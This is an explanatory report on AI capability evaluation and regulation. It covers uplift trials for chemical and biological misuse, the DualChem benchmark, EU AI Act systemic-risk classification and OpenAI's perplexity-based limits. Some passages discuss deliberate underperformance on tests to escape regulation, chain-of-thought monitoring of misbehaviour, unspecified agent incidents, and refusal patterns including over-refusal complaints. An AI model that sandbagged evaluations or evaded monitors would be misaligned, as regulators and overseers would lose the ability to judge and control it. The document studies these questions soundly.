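The studies with the largest effects all assessed only written work. Models are good at producing text, and a person can do well by copying a model's correct answer without understanding it. Hong and colleagues instead tested living cells and other physical samples, which a participant could spoil through clumsiness or contamination even with perfect instructions.

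The ratios in the table also measure different things. A rise from 5% to 25% is a fivefold increase, but 55% of the people without models in Hong's trial managed to grow cells, so the increase could not have exceeded 1.8-fold even if everyone with a model had succeeded. Anthropic's participants could get partial credit for a plan, whereas Hong's trial counted people as finishers only if they completed all three core tasks. Hong's measure of steps completed is closer to partial credit, and it favours the models more than the completion rate does.

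Even so, the different measures probably don't account for the whole gap. If the lack of a good written protocol were the main obstacle, a fivefold improvement in protocols would lead to a similar improvement in laboratory success. But Hong's participants could look up methods online, watch videos and repeat a task as often as they liked, so those without models had other ways to make up for a poor plan. UK AISI's result is good evidence that models weaken one barrier, the lack of written knowledge, but Hong's trial suggests that enough other barriers remained in 2025 to keep the overall benefit modest.

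### DualChem and questions with two possible uses

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a new chemistry exam for AI models that the data and testing company Scale AI developed with the US testing centre, now called CAISSI. The government chose the subject. The exam has 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and making substances. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them.

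Earlier tests of dangerous chemistry mostly used openly harmful requests. DualChem's questions are ambiguous, because the same process could make a useful substance or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 leading models on them. The models typically answered about 50% correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Scale keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in models' training data.

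With 600 questions, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about four points, so a lead of two or three points would mean little. The scores also don't measure uplift, which FedScoop defines as help beyond what a person already knows. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model, but no novices took part in the test as FedScoop describes it. A score of 67% doesn't show how much of the model's knowledge a beginner could have found online or could put to use.

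DualChem's findings about safeguards may be more useful. Scale expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. Models often rated a question's seriousness differently from experts, and they usually answered even when they had recognised a possible dual use. Answering an ambiguous question isn't always a mistake, since most people who ask about chemistry have ordinary reasons, and Fable 5's users had complained of too many refusals. The more worrying result, which a developer could act on whatever the model's rank, is that the models' refusals didn't match their own assessment of the risk.

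### What a study of uplift needs

On 24 November 2026 CAISSI published draft guidance on measuring uplift, despite reports that month of a halt to its research publications. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February. "SI" means super intelligence, as in the centre's new name. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the centre's earlier consultation on a separate draft about automated tests.

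A benchmark compares a model with another model or a human score, while an uplift study compares people who have a model with similar people who don't, so it needs volunteers, a control group and a realistic task. An uplift study can also show that the model made people worse at the task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not support. In Hong's main result, for example, slightly fewer people finished with models than without them.

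Unlike benchmarks, these trials need a control group, which is hard to keep free of AI help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI answers, that participants can use a model at home, and that people in the two groups may talk to each other. Hong and colleagues blocked AI search summaries and messaging apps, put the groups in separate rooms and banned study outside the sessions. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted occasionally using AI tools. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions, but a less careful trial could easily underestimate a model's effect.

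*STREAM (ChemBio)* also recommends stating what a study, particularly a small one, has enough power to show. Without that information, an official could read "no significant difference" as "no difference". Incentives can also change the results dramatically, according to the standard. Hong's participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol, but someone intent on causing harm might persist for much longer than the study's eight weeks.

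*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that these studies shouldn't aim for statistical power. Its researchers tried out a protocol on volunteers and then recommended describing in detail how a model changes people's behaviour, on the grounds that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Descriptive records were among the most useful parts of Hong's trial, since they showed where people got stuck and why the models failed to help. But companies and officials do make yes-or-no decisions, such as the ASL-3 designation and the withdrawal of Fable 5, and a description of a few people's behaviour can't establish whether the model made success more likely.

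Laboratory trials are also slow. Hong's participants finished in August 2025, but the results appeared the following February, after developers had released newer models. A government that waited for a trial before taking any precautions would usually be regulating models from the year before, so exams remain useful for early warning.

### Misuse by novices and by experts

A ten-point lead over the nearest rival on a virology exam is weak evidence that a new model is more dangerous in the hands of novices. The extra knowledge helps a novice only if it was what they lacked, they know how to ask for it, and the work doesn't also require skills that text can't teach. In Hong's trial, people could choose among the leading models of the day but often still couldn't get good help from them. A lower-scoring model might help a beginner more if it gave clearer instructions or caught mistakes in a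 photograph.

The same lead is more informative about experts. They can ask precise questions, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the work, so their use of a model is closer to the exam. But they also have colleagues and the scientific literature, so a model that repeats what they could look up may save them only time. The greater concern is help with something new, which is the subject of CB-2. An exam with an answer key can't test that directly, because someone already knows the answers. A regulator would learn more by giving experts the model and testing whether they solve unfamiliar problems faster or better than a similar group without it.

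A lead is most useful for deciding which model to study first in this way. It is a poor reason to restrict only the leader, because the runner-up may also outscore the experts. If both do, a regulator has much the same reason to examine each model's safeguards, though a model whose weights are released needs attention first.

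## The EU AI Act: a legal category defined by the most advanced models

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it defines that risk by comparing a model with the most advanced ones. How a model compares with its rivals therefore has direct legal consequences in the EU, even though it is weak evidence of danger in virology or hacking.

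Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also assess the risks, test the model by attacking it, secure it and report serious incidents, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission, which enforces these rules, wants developers to address dangers including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

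### How a model enters the category

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". It defines systemic risk as a risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm that can spread widely. Neither definition sets a fixed level of ability, and the Act doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced or how close to them a model has to be.

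Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model belongs in the category if technical evaluation, including benchmarks, shows that it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The European Commission can also add a model to the category if it considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent.

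For those decisions, Annex XIII requires the Commission to consider the model's size, training data, computation, types of input and output, and number of users. The Commission must also consider benchmarks and other evaluations, including of the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A popular model could therefore enter the category without being near the frontier.

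The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model qualifies or it becomes clear that the model will. When it notifies the Commission, the developer can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model stays in the category. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's guidelines allow a developer to base this argument on the model's capabilities. The obvious argument is that the model is much less capable than the best ones. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission says they will guide enforcement.

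The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, changed none of this. The National Law Review reports that they postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but kept the original timetable for general-purpose models. The Commission's text of 27 July 2026 shows no amendments to Articles 51 and 52, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the criteria in Annex XIII unchanged.

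### When the frontier moves on

GPT-5 led the Epoch Capabilities Index in August 2025 with 150 points. In September 2026 it was 17 points below the best model, though its capabilities had not changed. On a literal reading of Article 3, it no longer qualified as having high-impact capabilities. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities, so on that reading GPT-5's potential for misuse no longer counted as a systemic risk, even though it was also unchanged.

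In practice, GPT-5 would probably stay in the category. The compute presumption stays at 10^25 operations until the Commission amends it, and OpenAI very likely used more than that, though it hasn't published a figure. Article 52 also provides no obvious way for a model to leave the category once more advanced models have overtaken it. Developers can contest the classification when they notify the Commission, but only those whose models the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment, and they must wait at least six months after the designation. However, Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", so a later amendment could remove older models from the category.

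One can reasonably argue that GPT-5's risk really did fall. Defenders spent the intervening year using stronger models to find and fix software flaws, presumably including many that GPT-5 could have found. A criminal who lost access to GPT-5 would also now lose little, because Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download, scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index in April 2026.

However, defences don't improve everywhere at once. A small company that hasn't updated its software is as exposed to GPT-5 as it was in 2025, and software updates don't protect people from pathogens. Kimi K2.6 lowers GPT-5's marginal risk, but the total risk may have grown because more people can now get the same help. If newer closed models have better safeguards, criminals can't easily use them in place of GPT-5. If GPT-5 left the category and OpenAI then monitored it less, it could become more attractive to misuse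 than the newer models.

GPT-5's hacking risk has probably fallen somewhat, but there is much less reason to think its biological risk has. The 17-point gap doesn't establish whether the risk has fallen in either field, because it measures what other developers have achieved. A regulator would need to know whether likely targets are better protected and whether criminals can get the same help elsewhere.

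Models could leave the category quickly if its reference point moves with the frontier, which rises by about 14 points a year. If the Commission counted every model within 10 points of the leader as one of the most advanced, a model that led on its release would leave the category after about nine months (10/14 of a year). An open-weight model that started 8 points behind, the average gap Epoch found in early 2026, would leave after about seven weeks, although its weights would remain available indefinitely.

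A threshold that moves with the most advanced models is a sensible way to decide which models need new scrutiny. New dangers tend to appear first in the strongest models, so a regulator with few staff should test those first. A threshold fixed at GPT-5's level would also eventually cover most ordinary models. But moving the threshold shouldn't by itself end a developer's duties for an older model, which should end only when there is evidence that the particular danger has receded.

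### Counting operations or testing abilities

The compute presumption is easy to apply because a developer can calculate the total training compute before training ends, and a model cannot lower that figure by deliberately doing badly on a test. But the figure doesn't account for the quality of the training data, the efficiency of the training method, or any capability gained later from better agent software or longer reasoning.

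A fixed computation threshold gradually becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. If developers twice halved the computation needed for a given ability, a model that once took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train would take 0.95 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

The figure of 3.8 × 10^25 is a real estimate for Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. Digital Magazin attributes it to the Austrian regulator RTR. The presumption therefore covers that model, but a capability test might not, as *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) shows. This study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, combines several benchmarks into one score and compares it with that of a reference model. The study is by outside experts and does not represent the Commission's position.

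The method uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. In a trial with 33 models and four benchmarks, that combination accounted for 69% of the variation. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula was:

score = 2.60k + 3.27s + 2.30m + 1.98p − 5.25

Here k is the result on MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), s on GPQA-Diamond (science), m on MATH level 5 (difficult mathematics) and p on HumanEval (programming). Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustrative reference, so a model needed a score of about 0.99 to count as having high-impact capabilities.

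| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79% | 66% | 95% | 97% | 3.11 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 74% | 44% | 48% | 90% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 42% | 56% | 87% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73% | 36% | 45% | 83% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 7% | 27% | 23% | −2.66 |

Llama came 13th and fell well short of the threshold, although it was trained with nearly four times the computation that triggers the presumption. Under the guidelines, Meta could use a result like this to contest the classification. The presumption looks too broad here for identifying the frontier, but better suited to examining powerful models that nobody can recall, since none of the four tests takes account of Llama's public weights.

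The capability test also produces errors. DeepSeek-R1 came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer, a problem that would not affect a count of training operations. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the fault and call the trial a proof of concept, but in a real classification the same fault would have left out one of the strongest models of its day.

Models near the line are also hard to classify. The ranking barely changed when Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one benchmark, but a small change in a model's score could still change its legal category. Mistral Large missed the threshold by 0.05, and scoring 1.6 percentage points higher on GPQA-Diamond would have put it over.

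The study recommends updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the reference model every six months. It suggests that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would already have been a more realistic reference by July 2025. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that some models would drop out of the category as the threshold rose, which follows from the Act's definition. They would retire a benchmark when the top three models come within a point of its ceiling. That may be too late. GPT-5.5's 96% on GPQA-Diamond would not trigger the rule, even though the test now separates strong models poorly. The regulator could lower the ceiling to allow for faulty questions.

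A developer might also try to escape the category by scoring low on purpose. The study's first remedy is deterrence, since a poor public score would damage the developer's reputation. Its second is to let the regulator's result override the developer's if the regulator gets a much better score using the same methods. The second remedy is more reliable, but the regulator would need staff who can run the tests well.

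Even a perfect version of this score would only identify the most advanced models. The benchmarks it combines include academic biology questions but no test of hacking or dangerous biological abilities, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether the method is suitable for classifying systemic risk. The compute threshold is best used as an early warning that requires a developer to submit to tests. Which duties apply should then depend on tests for specific dangers, which neither the compute threshold nor the combined score provides.

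### Comparison with a model already judged safe

Developers can show they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

That chapter, published in July 2025, normally requires independent outside evaluators to test a model with systemic risk. It makes an exception for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model with regard to the risk in question. A reference model must meet these conditions:

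- It was on the market before the chapter appeared, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the Commission's AI Office.
- The developer knows enough about its abilities, design and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable.

The new model must not score more than negligibly higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any change in its design, behaviour or safeguards that would increase the risk. The developer must also leave a safety margin for missing information and measurement error.

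The Code's comparison is much more careful than the one in Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, which relied on one ability of a rival's closed model. Anthropic presumably couldn't examine that model's inner workings, and a tie on one task would not have been enough under the Code.

The exemption for older models is the weak point. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so it could in principle serve as a reference for biology without a full assessment under the Code, even though it had outscored most expert virologists. OpenAI would have to find no reasonable grounds for considering o3's risk unacceptable, and the exemption would depend mostly on that judgement. Small increases in risk could also accumulate if each new model became the reference for the next.

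### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Days earlier, Stan (2026) had reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff.

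The first formal requests for information followed within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to developers, including makers of some of the most advanced models, and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training content. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

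On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said developers should get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes him as saying that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases". No recall or fine has been reported so far. The agents' behaviour prompted the warning, and the safety questions concern precautions that rankings don't measure.

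Release dates also affect what the Commission can demand. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. OpenAI therefore has until then to make o3 comply, but GPT-5 came out five days after the cut-off and had to comply from the start.

A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" about a model. An alert may lead to designation even if the model is below the compute threshold. The panel met for the second time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. An alert based on evidence of a specific danger would be a sound reason to keep an older model in the category, even if newer models were far more advanced.

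## OpenAI's proposal to compare developers and set limits by perplexity

The EU identifies the most advanced models by their training computation and benchmark scores. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by another measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. He also wants them to agree on a perplexity level that none of them will pass until they can monitor AI better.

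### From probabilities to perplexity

In pretraining, a language model learns from a vast amount of text to predict each token from the ones before it. This produces a base model. Later stages, called post-training, teach the model to answer questions, reason at length and use tools.

At each point in a text, a base model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score the model, testers take the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next, and calculate −ln p. This is zero if the model was certain of the right token, and it grows as p shrinks. The average over all N tokens in the text is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity:

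L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e^L. Here is the calculation for a text of three tokens:

| Token | Probability the model gave it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.69 |
| Second | 25% | 1.39 |
| Third | 12.5% | 2.08 |

The average is 1.39, so the perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

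A better predictor makes a better compressor, because a program can store a text in less space by giving likely tokens short codes. The ideal code for a token of probability p is −log₂ p bits long, so the three tokens above would take one, two and three bits. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) plotted models' average benchmark scores against the bits they needed per character, and found that the points lay close to a straight line. This is good evidence for Pachocki's idea, although the work predates reasoning models.

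### What OpenAI published

Pachocki's OpenAI post *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards and links several levels to new abilities. The last two rows below come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, which summarises the rest of the post. The middle column converts the figures assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual in training.

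| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 (expected) | 2.0 | Further abilities, not yet known |

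The published figures must be logarithms of perplexity, because perplexity can't fall below 1, the value for a model that is always certain and always right. Any agreed limit would have to state the base of the logarithm. Otherwise two companies could agree to the same number but apply different limits, since a loss of 0.7 in natural logarithms is about 1.01 in base 2.

Small differences between the levels compound over a text. With natural logarithms, a model at 0.76 gives each correct token a probability about 16% higher, on average, than a model at 0.91. Over 100 tokens, it gives the true text a probability about three million times higher (e^15).

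OpenAI measured all this on a fixed sample of its own internal code, which it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Private code protects well against contamination, but it is a narrow sample of what people write. The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki concedes results on code are a poor measure of the overall capability of early models like GPT-2.

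### The case for a limit

Pachocki's argument starts from the premise that benchmarks are useful only for a short time. GPT-4 largely saturated the ones developers had used for GPT-2, and running GPT-2 on most of today's would make little sense. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that benchmark results also arrive late, since developers often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it.

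Developers can track loss throughout pretraining, long before anyone uses the model. Loss has also fallen predictably with more computation and data. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says the gains from larger training runs were consistent enough to become known as scaling laws. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team already preferred loss and perplexity to task benchmarks.

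Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", and he doubts that work on monitoring will keep up. The loss of OpenAI's models already fell steeply in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he warned in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at this pace for much longer.

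He therefore wants developers to commit to a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to reaching a concrete milestone before crossing it. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

Safety policies have used this if-then structure for years. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if the safeguards aren't ready. In its main example, X is the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Pachocki's X is a level of prediction loss, which doesn't specify a danger. But capability tests only find abilities that someone thought to test for. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear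 between 0.68 and 0.7, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A limit on loss would apply whether or not OpenAI had tests for those abilities.

On 30 November OpenAI followed the post with an essay that sets out two principles. The first is that evolving limits should apply to how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ", proposes using it alongside other evaluations, and ties the first threshold to how well people can monitor the model. The essay doesn't include a number for any threshold.

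Perplexity suits the second principle better than the first. A loss of 0.76 describes how well a model predicts a body of code, whereas an IQ score compares a person with other people. Setting a limit relative to human intelligence would require another measurement to connect loss with IQ.

### Comparing one company with another

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces the four weaknesses that Pachocki lists in his post. The first is that companies are hard to compare because they train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts. A developer that trains heavily on code will probably do better on OpenAI's sample than one that trains more on literature, even if their models are equally capable overall. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, also objects that different laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable.

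Average loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.80 on a file of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 800. A rival that predicts the file equally well but splits it into 900 longer tokens has the same total loss, so its average is 0.89. The rival looks worse by 0.09, which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

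Dividing the total by the number of characters solves this problem, and a shared test set would solve the problem of companies testing on different texts. OpenAI's code can't serve as that set, because rivals could then read it and train on it. A neutral organisation could instead collect new private text and code and run every company's base model on them. OpenAI's thresholds would not apply to the new set, so the company would have to run GPT-4 and its other old models on it to find the scores equivalent to 0.91 and 0.76.

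Microsoft has apparently made one such comparison already. According to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, Suleyman told staff in October that Microsoft had a stronger base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had trained it with a quarter of the computation. Outsiders can't check the claim, because the tests were private and drew on technical information about OpenAI's models that few other companies have. The claim is consistent with his objection to OpenAI's proposal, since two models can be compared on the same text even when their published scores can't. If he is right about the efficiency, that also favours perplexity as a measure, because a threshold based on training computation would treat Microsoft's model as much less advanced than OpenAI's, while one based on loss would not.

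*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests starting more modestly, with every leading developer publishing its scores even if nobody can yet compare them, because the trend within one company's models is already informative. That trend would show whether the company's pretraining was speeding up, but it wouldn't provide a common limit.

### Progress that loss doesn't register

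Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss, and this is the proposal's most important weakness for safety. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit somewhat below GPT-4's loss, OpenAI could probably have built GPT-5.2 without reaching it.

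Other measures of capability rose in those years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

Part of the flat stretch could be an artefact of OpenAI's change of tokenizer with GPT-4o. If the chart doesn't correct for the change, it may hide some improvement in the newer models. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.5 avoids this problem, because both came after the switch. Mowshowitz reads their scores as similar, yet their abilities were very different. GPT-4.5 was a disappointment when it came out in February 2025, and no model had by then completed one of UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 could sometimes take over the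 institute's whole simulated network. A regulator who knew only the models' loss would have had little reason to treat them differently.

A limit on loss alone would also encourage developers to spend more on post-training, where the limit has no effect. Pachocki acknowledges that the stages of training are becoming harder to separate. A company might therefore meet the limit without building a different model, because it could move some of its pretraining into a later stage and report the loss from before that stage.

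More pretraining does not always produce a better finished model. TechRadar's *'Catastrophic overtraining' could harm large language AI models* describes an experiment on two versions of the small model OLMo-1B. After fine-tuning (a further round of training on narrower data), the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% worse on some benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. This is weak evidence about models many times larger, but it is a reason to test the finished model as well as the base model.

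Pachocki's proposal includes "other measurements" besides loss. These would have to cover everything that post-training and agent software add, which accounted for most of the progress in 2024 and 2025. They would mostly be the capability tests that he considers short-lived.

### Can past models show where a danger begins?

Pachocki matched a sequence of loss levels to the abilities that appeared at them only afterwards, and he stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made the same point as a criticism in a reply quoted by Mowshowitz. If nobody predicted the earlier abilities from the loss, there is little reason to trust a prediction about the next ones.

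The mathematics example is the most persuasive, because OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another. The problems were not new, so the change must have come largely from the model or the way OpenAI used it. But a new model usually has better post-training as well as a lower loss, and the post doesn't separate the two. OpenAI could test the effect of loss alone by giving base models at 0.76 and 0.80 the same post-training and the same problems.

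Google DeepMind researchers object that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS. A model that assigns high probability to a common mistake will score well on text containing it. Loss is also averaged over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with hacking or biology, so a model could get much better at either while its average loss barely changed.

The post also acknowledges that the floor is unknown. Some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, so the loss can be written as L = H + D, where H is this floor and D is the part that a better model could still remove. If H is 0.60 for OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.69 reduces D from 0.16 to 0.09, a cut of 44%. If H is 0.30, the same step reduces D from 0.46 to 0.39, a cut of 15%. The next step on OpenAI's scale could therefore be a huge advance or a fairly ordinary one. *general capability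 and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about benchmarks. Their scores can show that one model is better than another, but a small increase in score may reflect a very large increase in ability.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about trends in AI, worries that the shape of the chart is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small.

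These objections count heavily against treating 0.7 as the point where a danger begins, but less against requiring developers to pause and test there. A company that reached an agreed loss could test for unfamiliar abilities before training further, and would lose some weeks if it found nothing. Such a rule needs only a rough connection between loss and capability, which the evidence supports. A ban on further training until someone invents a better monitor would set developers back much more, and a number from one company's private code is too weak a basis for it.

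### Rivals, verification and China

Publishing the figures had a downside for OpenAI because the chart shows competitors how quickly its pretraining is improving and, according to Mowshowitz, that its next internal model is well ahead of GPT-6.2. Competitors can't place their own models on the chart without OpenAI's code, so they learned more about how fast OpenAI is improving than about how their own models compare.

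Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. He hopes it will help the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, settle on common standards. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed perplexity as a natural metric for limits of this kind. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus wasn't sure perplexity was exactly the right metric, but preferred it to training computation because much recent progress comes from using computation more efficiently.

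People at METR support the proposal, but The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had accepted it. Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, though Mowshowitz complains that it hasn't named a specific alternative. The legislation that Amodei outlined on the same day as OpenAI's essay would combine risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators with limits on the speed of development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that it would also make companies meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore agree on thresholds but not on how to measure them. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

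Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also violate competition law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses this risk. A limit set by law would be safer for the companies than a private pact.

OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to Reuters reporting relayed by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Anyone who has the base model and the test text can easily recalculate a loss. It is much harder to confirm that the text was absent from the training data or that the company has handed over its best model. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could do both if they had enough access, but thezvi reports that developers haven't given them the full employee-like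 access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Pretraining results are among the secrets that developers have most reason to protect.

Open-weight models are easier to check after release, because anyone can measure the loss if the developer has published the base model. But a limit would have to apply before the weights are public, when an open-weight developer's figures are as private as any other developer's.

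Loss could still reveal weaknesses in these models that benchmarks miss. Suleyman argues in Semafor's *Mustafa Suleyman’s case against open-source AI shortcuts* that models trained on the outputs of stronger ones eventually fall behind on a wide range of general tasks. If so, a base model's loss on varied, unseen text might measure the gap more accurately than public tests that its developer had prepared for. Suleyman sells a competing product that he says uses no distillation, so his argument needs an independent test.

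Chinese developers would have little reason to join. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that in September the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's pacing plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, and that President Trump also rejected a slowdown. Since the leading Chinese models are roughly four to eight months behind, a shared limit would stop the American companies first. If the new monitoring tools took a year to develop, Chinese companies could reach the limit while the Americans were still waiting, and no one would know until then whether the Chinese companies would stop too.
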